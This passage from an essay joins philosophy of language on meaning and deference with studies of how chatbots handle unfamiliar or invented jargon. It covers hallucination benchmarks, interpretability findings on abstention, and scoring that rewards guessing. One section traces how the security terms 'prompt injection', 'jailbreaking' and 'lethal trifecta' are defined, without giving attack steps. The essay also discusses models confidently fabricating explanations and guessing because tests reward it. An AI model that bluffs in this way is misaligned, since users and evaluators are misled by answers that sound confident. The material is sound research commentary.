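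A chatbot could tell an employee exactly what the manager wants and still define "bikeshedding" wrongly, or define it correctly and misunderstand the manager. Lepore and Ludwig observe that a listener who takes words in their conventional sense needs some reason to believe the speaker is using them that way.

Davidson recognised the difference between understanding a speaker and reporting usage, but he wasn't much interested in reports of usage. When he read an article that used "malaprop" as a common noun, he wrongly thought that only "malapropism" was correct. He had still understood the writer. His mistake was only about what he would have found in a good dictionary or by "polling a pod of experts", and he considered this sort of error philosophically uninteresting. But someone who types a phrase and the word "meaning" into a search engine usually wants the result of such a poll. Davidson's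 argument therefore supports a model's attempts to work out what its users mean, but not the practice of presenting its own guess as a community's usage.

*FFE-Hallu* (2026), a benchmark of Persian idioms and proverbs, tests whether models can tell real expressions from invented ones. Its fake expressions have the grammar, tone and metaphorical style of real ones. Models must judge in one prompt whether an expression is fake and in another whether it is real. A model that accepts a fake expression is marked wrong, however well it could have interpreted someone who used it. The test is easier in one respect than the searches by Google's users, because both prompts raise the possibility that the expression doesn't exist, while adding "meaning" to a search implies that it does.

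### When nobody can correct the guess

Mrs Malaprop's listener can also ask her what she meant if he isn't sure, and her answer will show whether he guessed right. In *Overhearing uninterpreted sounds*, Lazurca argues that Davidson's account depends on such exchanges. Jack tells Jill that it is "auspicious" that she wasn't invited to a party, and Jill replies that she found it "ambitious". Both mean suspicious. Each knows what their own word means and can use that to work out the other's. Jane, who is eavesdropping, can discover that the two words mean the same thing, but in Lazurca's view she can't discover what they mean. Lazurca concludes that people who can't take part in a conversation need to know something of the speakers' language in advance.

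The story doesn't quite show this, because the rest of the conversation is in ordinary English and Jane could probably guess "suspicious" from it. Lazurca answers that Davidson's account has to work even when speakers have no words in common. That is a fair demand on a general theory of communication. But most jargon occurs among ordinary words, so a reader who wasn't part of the conversation can often make a good guess, though they can't check it with the speaker.

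Lazurca compares Jane to someone reading private letters or ancient inscriptions. A language model in training is in a similar position because it learns largely from what people wrote for one another. A chatbot can ask its user a question, but the user can only settle what the user meant. *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal* (Mehta, 2026) describes a person who searched for "you mean a lot to me" and got a reply that treated the words as a message to the system. The person noticed the mistake at once and joked that the AI thought they were flirting. A newcomer who gets a wrong explanation of "double crux" has no such way of noticing, and CFAR's instructors aren't there to correct it. So whether a model should ask before it guesses depends partly on whether the user could know the answer.

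A defender of Davidson could reply that a prior theory can include anything a listener knows about a speaker, such as her job. A listener who knows that the speaker teaches at CFAR should be prepared to take "double crux" as the name of CFAR's technique. This reply removes much of the conflict between Davidson and people who would rather look the term up, but it requires the listener to know something about how CFAR's instructors talk.

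## Whose usage fixes what a term means

Knowing how CFAR's instructors talk helps a listener only if their usage fixes what the term means. For "double crux" it clearly does, since they invented the technique and still teach it. Other terms have several groups of users who disagree, and the four views differ on whose usage decides. Mandelkern and Linzen look to the community where the word has its history, Hattiangadi and Schoubye to whichever usage the speaker intends to follow, and Butlin to the experts who would correct the speaker. Davidson thinks two people can understand each other without any of these.

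### Sharing a meaning without deferring

Many externalists think that people who share a word's meaning must defer to somebody. Cappelen and Deutsch, in *Reference Without Deference*, reject two versions of this requirement. *Expert deference* requires non-experts to defer to experts in order to use certain words competently. *Communal deference*, which comes from Kripke's remark about the aardvark, requires speakers to intend to use a word with the meaning it has in their community.

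Cappelen and Deutsch also deny that Putnam and Burge ever required deference to experts. The word "deference" doesn't occur in Putnam's paper. They take his remark that people who own gold can rely on others to mean only that the owners may need help to find out whether something is gold. In the arthritis case, Burge stipulates that the word has a wider meaning in the other society, and the patient's attitude to doctors plays no part. Cappelen and Deutsch make the same argument with a proper name, in an example that doesn't depend on experts. Max knows little about Alfred except that he is a doorman at a bar in Hoboken. If Alfred's identical twin had borne the name and done the job instead, Max would have been thinking about the twin, though nothing inside Max would have been different.

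This is a fair reading of Burge's 1979 paper but too strong as a claim about his views overall. *Ideal DoLLs as Ideology* (Engelhardt 2019) quotes a later essay in which Burge describes a "vast, ragged network of interdependence" that rests on "patterns of deference" leading back to the most competent speakers. Putnam also wrote that the state of the whole linguistic community fixes what such words apply to, which goes beyond asking an expert whether a ring is gold. But neither passage requires every speaker to have a deferential attitude, and that requirement is the main target of the criticism.

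Cappelen and Deutsch then ask who the experts could be. A leading specialist on arthritis may speak only Mandarin and never have heard the English word. A linguist may know the word's whole history and be as confused as anyone about the disease. An English-speaking doctor seems a better candidate, but a brilliant rheumatologist who learned English late might wrongly think that "arthritis" covers ailments outside the joints. Counting only the experts who use the word correctly would be circular, because their usage is supposed to determine which uses are correct. The problem is less serious for much jargon. For example, the people who know most about double crux are also the people who use the phrase most.

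Their other examples are of people who don't defer to experts but still seem to share the meaning. Someone who takes religious gurus to be the authorities on arthritis can still talk about arthritis, and so can a rebel who refuses to follow experts because he thinks they serve an unjust system. Some words, such as "tall", have no experts to defer to. Cappelen was once on a flight with all the world's experts on quotation, and if it had crashed, everyone else could have gone on talking about quotation. Wanting to defer also isn't enough to share a meaning. If Bob uses "dog" to mean cat, Max can't make his "dog" mean cat just by intending to use the word as Bob does.

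Cappelen and Deutsch argue against communal deference with the example of an anarchist whose neighbour mentions a newborn daughter called Alpha. The anarchist has read Kripke and trained himself never to form the intention Kripke describes, yet when he complains that Alpha screams at night, he is talking about the baby. One could reply that he defers in his behaviour, even if he denies it. Cappelen and Deutsch answer that they can stipulate that he refuses to do whatever supposedly counts as deferring. That answer seems too quick. Suppose the neighbour tells him that the screaming child is Alpha's twin brother, and he still calls that child Alpha after many such corrections. It is then much less clear that he means the neighbour's daughter. The example shows that speakers don't need a conscious intention to defer, but it doesn't show that they can ignore every correction and keep the community's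 meaning.

Kripke added his condition partly to explain how names change their reference. Cappelen and Deutsch reply that "Madagascar" came to refer to the island because Marco Polo misunderstood the people who used the name before him, not because he wanted to depart from their usage. They think causal connections between speakers hold a word's uses together, and they decline to give necessary and sufficient conditions for the right connections. If they are right, lacking a deferential intention doesn't prevent a language model from sharing our meanings, which removes one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main objections. But Cappelen and Deutsch's account is little help when two groups connected to the same origin use a term differently.

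### What arguments about words reveal

De Brabanter and Leclercq treat deference as something researchers can study by observing speakers. They think speakers reveal it in disputes about words, when each side appeals to whatever it believes settles the meaning.

Sometimes the two sides accept the same kind of authority but choose different authorities of that kind. Kim, an American, tells her British partner Tom to put his pants on, and Tom replies that he is already wearing pants. Kim is following common American usage, and Tom is following common British usage. Two people who argue about whether waterboarding is torture may both appeal to an official definition, one from the United Nations and the other from a 2002 US Department of Justice document, which required pain as severe as that of organ failure or death. Two scientists may agree that the nature of genes determines what "gene" means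 but disagree about whether biochemistry or evolutionary theory reveals that nature.

In other disputes, the sides accept different kinds of authority. One person says a tomato salad is a fruit salad because botanists class tomatoes as fruit, and another answers that nobody uses "fruit" that way. De Brabanter and Leclercq think such disagreements are deeper. Someone who already lets official definitions settle what a word means can adopt a new definition fairly easily, but someone who thinks no definition could settle it has no reason to.

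Cappelen and Deutsch can accept all this. The fact that people defer doesn't show that deference gives words their meanings, and speakers may be as wrong about what fixes meaning as they are about other things. But for a chatbot, a speaker's appeals are useful evidence of whose usage they are following. Tom's reply shows that he is following British usage, whichever theory of the meaning of "pants" is correct.

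### Must somebody know what the word means?

Recanati concluded that a term is empty if everyone who uses it relies on someone else for its meaning, because a chain of deference must end with someone who uses the word without deferring. Thuns (2020), in *Semantic Deference and Groundedness*, illustrates this with a religious sect whose members believe that Jesus Christ and John Lennon are "alpha-enlightened", although nobody, including the guru, understands the phrase. To outsiders, such a term can look like any other, as with the invented disease bixonimania.

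Recanati's principle sounds right for the sect, but Thuns rejects it in general because it is hard to say who is at the end of an ordinary chain. It can't always be the nearest teacher. In a variant of the Cicero example, the teacher wrongly uses "synecdoche" for all metonymies (figures of speech that name a thing by something associated with it), and the student takes back the claim about Cicero when a linguist denies it. The student has plainly changed their mind, but if their word had switched from the teacher's meaning to the linguist's, they would only have changed the subject.

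The experts as a group are a better candidate. But each expert may defer to others, as when scientists studying a disease each know a different part of the subject, so no one uses the word without deferring. For words such as "water", today's experts only stand in for what inquiry would finally establish, so the chain of deference could end only with ideal future experts. Thuns thinks this assumes too much, since nature and future speakers may never settle what today's words mean. Biologists discovered that crocodiles are more closely related to birds than to other reptiles, but people didn't start calling birds reptiles, even though the old use of the word no longer matches a scientific group. Thuns concludes that many terms may have partly unsettled meanings, even though they seem definite to their users.

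If a term can have meaning without a final authority, the problem with "alpha-enlightened" is probably that the sect's members have no way to tell whether a third person is alpha-enlightened. Programmers have no final authority on "bikeshedding" either, but they would agree about most cases. A model can therefore look for the pattern of agreement among people who use a term like "bikeshedding", even if the term may have no single correct definition.

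### Authority without expertise

Engelhardt argues that people may defer not only to those who know more, as the discussion so far has assumed, but also to those with more power. In 1893 the US Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes were vegetables for import taxes, though botanists class them as fruit. The legal meaning of "fruit" has followed that ruling since then. It would have done so even if dozens of better-informed lawyers had publicly disagreed, or if the judges had taken bribes. In the European Union, the legal term "fruit" covers carrots.

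Engelhardt also argues, more controversially, that if a society's norms make it appropriate for one group to correct everybody else's use of a word, that group receives deference for the word. Engelhardt thinks that patriarchy and white supremacy create such norms for nearly all words. As evidence, the paper cites the writer Rebecca Solnit's story of a man who interrupted her to describe an important book, which turned out to be hers. On this view, philosophers hide the effects of oppression on meaning when they picture a division of linguistic labour in which deference always goes to the knowledgeable.

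The tomato ruling is convincing, but another of Engelhardt's examples is a problem for the wider claim. Some men have corrected female gynaecologists about the word "vulva". If social standing determined the word's meaning, these men would have been right. Engelhardt allows that one norm can override another, and medical expertise presumably does so here. Power seems more likely to decide a word's meaning when the weaker group's knowledge has no official standing. De Brabanter and Leclercq mention Canadians who think that only First Nations peoples should decide how words such as "Indian" are used. Treating the most frequent usage as correct would be a poor way for a model to settle that question, because it would favour whoever had published the most text.

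### Communities without borders

The boundaries of a community are also hard to draw. According to *Semantic Externalism, Language Variation, and Sociolinguistic Accommodation* (Lassiter 2008), each village from Assam to Afghanistan speaks a little differently from the next. Neighbours understand each other all the way along, but the area contains hundreds of forms of speech whose users can't understand one another, so any border would be arbitrary. The same problem arises on a small scale. Suppose Burge's patient, whom Lassiter calls Jim, tells his wife that he has arthritis in his thigh, and the whole neighbourhood gradually picks up his wider use of the word. It is hard to say how many people must use it this way before it counts as a dialect rather than a mistake.

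Lassiter solves this by letting the speaker determine the community. What a word means when someone uses it depends on whom that person would defer to in that situation if they had the relevant information. Jim would accept his doctor's correction, so his claim was false even before he saw the doctor. But if he later adopts the medical meaning at the doctor's surgery and keeps the wider one at home, he switches between two dialects and is right in both. Similarly, a New Zealander who says "Tea will be at 6:30" may mean dinner, and would say "dinner" instead if they realised the guest expected a hot drink.

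This account explains how a mistake can become correct. The Old English word that became "bead" meant prayer. People counted their prayers on strings of beads, so a child who heard someone say he was counting his beads could easily think the word meant the little balls. The child was wrong as long as he would have deferred to the adults. In Lassiter's version, the new meaning became correct once children who shared the mistake saw themselves as a group and deferred to one another when they talked among themselves.

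Cappelen and Deutsch's anarchist is a counterexample to Lassiter's account if he really has no disposition to defer to anyone. Lassiter would say that the anarchist can mean whatever he likes but isolates himself by doing so, yet the anarchist still wants his neighbour to understand him. Lassiter's account may therefore fail in odd cases as a general theory of reference, but it explains better than Cappelen and Deutsch's how one word can have two correct uses, which is common with jargon.

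### How "prompt injection" lost its definition

The technical term "prompt injection" is a recent example of this process. In *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, Willison (2025) recounts coining it in September 2022. He noticed people discussing a security flaw that had no name and tried to supply one, though he hadn't discovered the flaw himself. He chose the name because the flaw resembles SQL injection, an older problem in software that uses databases. In both cases, a program joins trusted instructions to text from an untrusted source.

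Willison expected the meaning of "prompt injection" to be obvious. But many people had never heard of SQL injection and thought the term obviously meant putting a bad prompt into a chatbot. Willison calls that "jailbreaking", which means getting a model to break its own rules. He concluded that people who hear a new term don't try to find its definition and just "take a guess". He wrote a post to explain the difference, but reported that nobody read it.

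Experts were divided too. In January 2024, Willison (2024) complained that NIST, the US government's standards agency, had wrongly classed jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. A month later, Schulhoff (2024) wrote in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* that he had made the same mistake until a conversation on the social network X "completely changed" his mind. Like Burge's patient, he treated his earlier usage as an error rather than a meaning of his own, which is good evidence that some specialists defer. In March, Willison was still seeing people confuse the two terms.

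The experts haven't agreed since. NIST's glossary entry for *prompt injection*, taken from a 2025 report, defines the term by whether untrusted input is joined to a more trusted party's prompt. This is close to Willison's definition, though a jailbreak that a user types into a developer's chatbot might still fit it. According to Pillar Security's *the terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, two other standard references, OWASP's 2025 list of risks and MITRE ATLAS, class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. The comparison with SQL injection behind the name is also disputed. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, keeps Willison's sense but warns that overlooking the differences between the two flaws can undermine defences. So people who know where the name came from can also draw the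 wrong conclusions from it.

Willison chose his next term, the "lethal trifecta", so that nobody could guess its meaning. It refers to the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. Readers can tell from the name that there are three things but not what they are, and he hoped this would make them search for his description. The plan is sensible for human readers, who know that they don't know the three things, but a model could invent three plausible dangers as fluently as Google's system explained the saying about the badger.

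Willison uses the software writer Martin Fowler's term "semantic diffusion" for what happens when a coined term's definition weakens as it spreads. In March 2025 Willison feared that this was happening to "vibe coding", because people were using it for any programming with AI. By October he thought the term was well established in a narrower sense, for building software by prompting an AI and paying no attention to how the code works. He had also decided that enough people finally agreed on a definition of "agent", which no one person coined, for the word to be useful. Drift can therefore slow or reverse, so a model needs recent evidence to report on it.

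The person who coins a term has no special authority over what it means. According to The American Scholar's *Recoined and Recalcitrant*, linguists take it for granted that new words will develop meanings their makers never intended. It can also be unclear who coined a term. In August 2026, Willison credited Niklas Gruhn with "meat proxy", meaning someone who passes on an AI's output without checking it, then added that Frank Allenby had used the phrase similarly in March.

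### When the coiner and the crowd disagree

Suppose a user asks a chatbot what "prompt injection" means. The theories suggest different answers.

| Theory | What the term means | What the chatbot should put first |
|---|---|---|
| Cappelen and Deutsch | what Willison named, unless the term's reference has since shifted | Willison's sense, with the broader use as a common mistake |
| De Brabanter and Leclercq | depends on whether a definition or general usage settles it, which speakers dispute | each sense, with the authority behind it |
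| Thuns | possibly not fully settled | the fact that specialists disagree |
| Engelhardt | whatever the people with the standing to correct others say it means | the definition that binds the user, if there is one |
| Lassiter | Willison's sense among those who would defer to him, the broader sense in groups that have settled on it | the sense of the people the user wants to talk to |

Cappelen and Deutsch's answer depends on whether the shift has already happened, and they give no test for that. The people who guessed presumably thought they were using the phrase as everybody else did, so they didn't wish to change its meaning. That doesn't show that its meaning stayed the same, since the meaning of "Madagascar" changed even though Marco Polo didn't wish to change it.

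In practice the theories conflict less than they appear to in the table, because a chatbot can say who uses the term and how. It could answer that Willison coined "prompt injection" for joining trusted instructions to untrusted text, that many people also use it for jailbreaking, and that official references differ. Someone who holds any of these theories can accept those statements, and would object only if the chatbot gave one sense as the meaning and left out the other.

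The order of the senses still matters, since many users will read only the first sentence. A developer should get Willison's sense first, because the two problems may need different defences. Someone puzzled by a news story that uses the phrase for jailbreaking needs the broader sense first, since the journalist meant that one. The coiner's sense shouldn't come first forever. "Bead" originally meant "prayer", but most people who ask about beads today would want that meaning only as history.

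A chatbot can usually identify the relevant community in four steps:

1. Find the speaker. If the user is asking about a document, this is the document's author. A lawyer who asks about the "bias" in a statistician's report needs the statistician's sense.
2. Look at the setting for signs of whose correction the speaker would accept, such as a profession, a country, a mailing list or a contract with its own definitions.
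3. Ask what the user wants to do. Someone who wants to understand a text needs its author's sense, someone who wants to practise a technique needs the practitioners' sense, and someone who has to obey a rule needs the sense of whoever enforces it.
4. Check the result against something that members of that group have written. If two groups remain possible, give both senses and say whose they are.

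Suppose a user pastes in a product page that advertises "prompt injection protection" and asks whether to buy the product. Pillar Security notes that sellers' pages often don't specify which problems their products cover, and an advertisement doesn't indicate whose definition the seller follows. The user wants to know what the product would protect against, and can't learn that from either Willison's definition or the common one. The chatbot should explain both senses and tell the user to ask the seller which one is meant.

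## Whether models notice that a term is unknown to them

A chatbot will search for a term or ask about it only if its processing registers the term as unfamiliar. People usually notice when a word is new to them, even if they then guess at its meaning, as many did with "prompt injection". A language model can fluently continue any string of words, so it may treat a term it has never encountered just like a familiar one.

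Researchers can test whether models notice unknown terms by asking about terms that nobody uses. Any confident explanation of such a term must be made up, so researchers don't need to know a correct answer. Google's users did this informally with invented idioms, but they mostly shared the funniest results, so those examples can't show how often a system makes this mistake.

### Sixty thousand made-up terms

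Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, tested models on 62,411 non-existent concepts, made up of 36,901 technical terms and 25,510 names of events, places and creative works. They derived these from 17 collections of real terms and names, including lists of diseases, legal terms and scientific vocabulary.

To make a term, their program first created new words by joining the beginning of one real word to the end of another, so "enteric" and "macromolecule" gave "entermolecule". It then replaced half the words of a real term with others from a pool of real and blended words, which turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". To make a name, it added a distinctive phrase to a pattern common in real names. For example, it added "Intelligent Human" to "Methods in" to name a conference "Methods in Intelligent Human".

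Jung and Gonen then searched for each of the 109,573 candidates in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents, and discarded the 31,001 that appeared there at least once. Of those, 5,549 appeared more than a thousand times. Shuffling technical vocabulary therefore often produces a phrase that people already use, which makes it somewhat reasonable for a model to treat an unfamiliar combination as real.

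Two fluent English speakers rated a sample of the surviving terms. They judged the made-up terms about as well formed and specific as rare real ones, though the made-up names sounded more generic than real names. The raters hardly agreed on which terms looked well formed, and neither was a specialist, so a pharmacologist might have spotted more of the fakes.

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each answer was an abstention. Jung and Gonen defined abstention broadly to include expressing doubt, asking for context, and suggesting that the user had misspelled a real term. Guessing at a meaning from the term's parts also counted if the model presented it as a guess. An answer failed only if it gave information about the concept as though it existed, as Google's system did when it called the saying about the badger an idiom. On a sample of 120 answers, the judge agreed with four human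 annotators about as well as they agreed with one another.

### "Does it exist?" and "What does it mean?"

Jung and Gonen ran the full test on six widely used models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. On average, these models accepted a non-existent concept in 16.2% of queries about whether it existed, but explained it in 33.4% of queries about what it meant. Asking what a concept means presupposes that it exists, and the models often explained a concept they would have rejected if asked directly whether it existed.

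The models differed widely. Across all the basic question types, Llama 3.1 8B invented answers 7.3% of the time and Gemma 3 12B 73.3% of the time. Without Gemma 3, the average error rates fall to about 10% for questions about existence and 23% for questions about meaning, which is still more than twice as high. Gemma 3's smaller predecessor, Gemma 2 9B, had an overall rate of only about 16.5%, so the ability to notice unknown terms can get much worse from one generation to the next.

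Jung and Gonen tested more models on a subset of 1,060 made-up terms. The table shows how often some of these models answered as though the term were real.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.9% | 50.9% | 5.9% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.2% | 8.0% | 1.8% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3.8% | 13.7% | 6.9% |
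| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.3% | 33.2% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% |

Most of these models were much more willing to define a made-up term than to date it. Jung and Gonen suggest that a question about a date allows fewer plausible answers. With jargon, the reason may be more specific: a term's parts suggest a meaning but not a year. A model can build a definition of "entermolecule chemistry" from "molecule" and "chemistry" without any other information about the term. If that is right, the surface reading both misleads models about what a term means and makes them less likely to say that they don't recognize it. A user who suspects that a model doesn't recognize a term could ask when the term originated, although GPT-OSS invented dates as readily as definitions.

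Jung and Gonen found that models also tended to invent answers more often when a fake concept's wording was more probable or when the concept was closer to the real one it came from. The correlations were only about 0.2, but they had the same direction in all seven models.

### Larger, newer and more specialised models

The evidence is mixed on whether these errors become rarer as models improve. Within the Qwen 3 family, models generally did better as size increased up to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion-parameter model did worse. Llama's 70-billion-parameter model explained made-up terms almost twice as often as the 8-billion-parameter one. The larger Llama is also a later version, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but neither change was enough to solve the problem.

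Gemini 3.6 Flash invented answers less often than Gemini 2.5 Flash when asked for the date of a made-up event or work (14.3% against 37.8%), but more often when asked for the meaning of a made-up term (41.6% against 33.2%). It rejected about 94% of the terms when asked whether they existed, so it explained many terms that it would have rejected if asked that question.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did well when asked whether a term exists but badly on the other questions. DeepSeek-R1 32B accepted only 9.4% of the made-up terms as real but explained 67.0% of them. GPT-OSS explained 54.8% of the made-up terms at the low reasoning setting and 41.0% at the medium one. However, it ran out of space before finishing about a fifth of its answers at the medium setting, and Jung and Gonen counted only the finished ones. If the unfinished answers were mostly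 about terms it would have explained, the improvement is smaller than it looks.

Specialist training can make a model either less or more likely to invent answers about terms that don't exist. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3 4B, gave invented answers about made-up medical terms 47.2% of the time, compared with 90.1% for the general model. But BioMistral did worse than the general Mistral model on medical terms (76.0% against 66.8%), and the legal model SaulLM did worse than Mistral on legal terms (89.7% against 63.8%). Training on specialist texts may teach a model how a field's definitions sound as well as which terms the field contains, which could explain the mixed results.

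### Models that doubt real terms too

A model that declined every question would get a perfect score on made-up concepts, so Jung and Gonen also asked about real concepts that occur at least 500 times in Dolma. Most models abstained more often on the made-up concepts than on the real ones, so they were responding to some difference between the two. But the three models that did best on the made-up concepts (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B) also tended to abstain more on the real ones. Part of their success seems to come from general caution rather than from recognising which terms they don't know.

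Across 64 combinations of model, question type and concept type, abstention rates on rare concepts (those with no more than 15 occurrences in Dolma) and made-up concepts had a correlation of 0.78. The correlation between common and made-up concepts was only 0.31. Models also abstained in similar ways on rare and made-up concepts, for example by expressing uncertainty, whereas on common concepts they more often responded that the question didn't apply.

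This result makes the test relevant to real jargon. A model that explains "entermolecule chemistry" will probably also explain a small project's in-joke that it has seen only a few times, based on what the words suggest. A cautious model will probably say that it doesn't know the in-joke, which may be the best answer it can give if it has seen only a few passing uses.

An abstention can also contain invented claims. When Jung and Gonen inspected 64 abstentions by hand, they found false or invented claims about related things in 11 of them. Asked about a made-up "Delta Air train crash", Mistral replied that this was not a widely known incident, then invented a 2017 collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport. A reader would probably trust the invented collision more because it followed an abstention.

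### Real terminology that makes no sense

A model can at least notice an unfamiliar word. BullshitBench v2, a test by Peter Gostev, instead uses real technical terms in 100 questions that make no sense. The project's page, petergpt's *BullshitBench v2*, lists 40 questions about software and 15 each about finance, law, medicine and physics. Gostev constructed them with 13 techniques, such as inventing a plausible framework or applying a real mechanism where it doesn't belong. One question uses the phrase "fiduciary intensity" as if lawyers could measure it in the paragraphs of a board resolution.

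Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) grade each answer. An answer gets the top grade, "clear pushback", if it clearly rejects the broken premise. It gets the middle grade if it raises problems but still works with the premise, and the lowest if it treats the premise as valid.

Arena, a company that ranks AI models, reports results from spring 2026 for 88 configurations, meaning models at particular reasoning settings. The rate of clear pushback ranged from 2% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, and Claude models took the top 11 places. The best results from other companies included 78% for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, 67% for a version of xAI's Grok 4.20, and 48% each for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In May 2026 petergpt added GPT-5.5 chat, which clearly pushed back on 34 questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27. These scores are more than six months old,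 so they are weak evidence about the newest models.

Progress has been quick but uneven. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that models from every company accepted nonsense at least half the time until the third quarter of 2025. OpenAI's models went from rejecting 12% of nonsense prompts with GPT-4o to 48% with GPT-5.4, a large improvement, although Arena says they haven't improved much. Google's models rose from 15% to 48%, then fell to 37% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

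More reasoning did not reliably help. Arena suggests this is because developers train models to solve whatever problem they get, so a model with more time uses it to build an answer instead of checking the premise. This explanation would also fit the reasoning models' results on PhantomBench.

*BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique* offers another explanation, that the grading rewards a style of refusal as well as the detection of nonsense. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that "fiduciary intensity" is not a standard legal term, then defined it anyway and built a scoring system around it. All three judges gave this answer the lowest grade, the same as for an answer that noticed nothing. An automatic search for phrases such as "not a real concept" found explicit signs of detection in about 6% of the answers with the lowest grade.

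Among 25 pairs that compared the same model at different reasoning levels, more reasoning raised the score in 8, lowered it in 11 and made little difference in 6. Changes in answer length may explain part of this. More reasoning tended to make Claude's answers shorter and other models' answers longer, and an objection can be easy to miss in a long answer. The correlation between the change in length and the change in score was −0.38, so length accounts for only about a seventh of the variation.

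The criticism is fair about the label "detection rate" but barely affects the ranking. If the graders had given the middle grade to every failed answer with explicit signs of detection, OpenAI's average would have risen from 0.769 to 0.782 on a scale from 0 to 2, and Anthropic's from 1.352 to 1.364. According to the critique itself, what the user takes away is a legitimate thing to measure. Someone who receives a scoring system for fiduciary intensity will probably use it, regardless of how the answer's first sentence described the term.

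The Claude judge was the most even-handed of the three, which lessens the concern about Claude Sonnet 4.6 grading its own answers. The GPT judge scored OpenAI's models 0.26 points higher than the other two judges did.

A more serious problem for jargon is that all 100 questions are nonsense, so a model that rejected everything would score 100%. New jargon often looks like the questions in this test. Programmers, for example, borrowed a word from finance to form "technical debt", which means the future work that a shortcut in the code will cause. When the term was new, a model that rejected every phrase that combined words from different fields would have rejected it, even though it was useful. A better test would mix the nonsense with real but odd-sounding terms and give credit for telling them apart.

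### How a familiar name can switch off "I don't know"

Models respond differently when asked whether a term exists than when asked what it means. This suggests that they have some information about which terms are unknown to them but often fail to use it. Researchers have looked for this information inside models.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined Google's Gemma 2 models with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal state into many signals, only a few of which are active at once. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong. They found some signals that were active almost only on known names and others that were active almost only on unknown ones.

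The same signals worked for all four types of name. The signal for known names was active on the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and the one for unknown names was active on "Turquoise Submarine", even though "turquoise" and "submarine" are ordinary words and the phrase closely resembles a famous title. In principle, then, a model could also detect that multi-word jargon such as "double crux" is new to it, even if it recognises both words.

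Ferrando and colleagues also tested whether the signals affect a model's answers. When they strengthened the signal for unknown names, the smaller Gemma 2 model declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. The same change could also make it decline a question about a well-known basketball player. When they instead strengthened the signal for known names, a model that had declined to answer about a made-up player, Wilson Brown, invented facts about him. The effects were weaker in larger models. The researchers had found the signals in the version of the model that only continues text, but the same signals also controlled refusals in the chat version. This suggests that the model could already recognise unknown names, and that later training connected this ability to saying "I don't know".

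In 2025 Anthropic's researchers described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, the model declines to answer by default, and signals for known entities suppress this default. The mechanism fails when a name is familiar enough to switch off the default but the model lacks the facts needed to answer. The model then produces a plausible answer instead of declining.

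Jargon seems especially likely to cause this failure. A model may have seen "double crux" many times in passing ("we tried a double crux last night") without ever seeing what the technique requires. The phrase would then be familiar, the default would be off, and the model would have to build a definition from the two words alone. This is a conjecture, because the experiments used names of people, places and works, not technical terms.

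A model can also recognize a term but have learned something false about it. The follow-up work on Gemma 2 found that the model, in Arabic, confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and the researchers could still steer its answers despite the false belief. Similarly, a model that had learned "double crux" from outsiders' guesses might register the phrase as known, so there would be no signal of ignorance to alert the model or its user.

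Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied why a model may answer even when it does have a signal that it shouldn't. Just before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible first token a score. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among tokens that begin an answer, such as "Yes", and subtracted the highest among tokens that begin an abstention, such as the start of "I don't know":

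margin = best score for answering − best score for abstaining

A positive margin means the model is about to answer. The sign of the margin matched what models then did in 97.6% of cases.

Nguyen and colleagues tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions with and without answers. The models' preference for answering over abstaining was usually weaker for unanswerable questions, so they had some information about the difference. But they still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. The researchers traced the decision to a small share of each model's components, typically about 5%. Components that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that favoured abstaining came later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. Strengthening the first group tenfold almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions, but strengthening the second group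 even a thousandfold didn't eliminate unsupported answers.

In Anthropic's account, declining is the default, while in this one the push to answer builds up first. Both may still be right, because the models and tasks differed. Anthropic's mechanism concerns familiar and unfamiliar names, while Nguyen and colleagues used questions with no definite answer or with missing information, in which every word might be familiar.

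Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small program to read those components and decide whether the model should answer. It was right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own margins, and it cut unnecessary abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. So a developer can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other, at least on such questions.

### Why guessing pays

If models have information about their own ignorance, training ought to teach them to use it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers' tests reward guessing instead. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly averages 0.1 points if it guesses and none if it abstains, so it always does better to guess. The paper compares this to students bluffing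 in exams. If two models differ only in that one says when it is unsure and the other guesses, the one that guesses will score higher, although the other is more trustworthy.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists several of the best-known tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Kalai and colleagues think that adding a few tests for hallucination won't change much while tests like these dominate the rankings, so they want to change how the existing tests are scored. If a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost three, a model with probability *p* of being right could expect *p* − 3(1 − *p*) points from guessing. That is positive only if *p* is above 75%, so a less confident model would do better to abstain.

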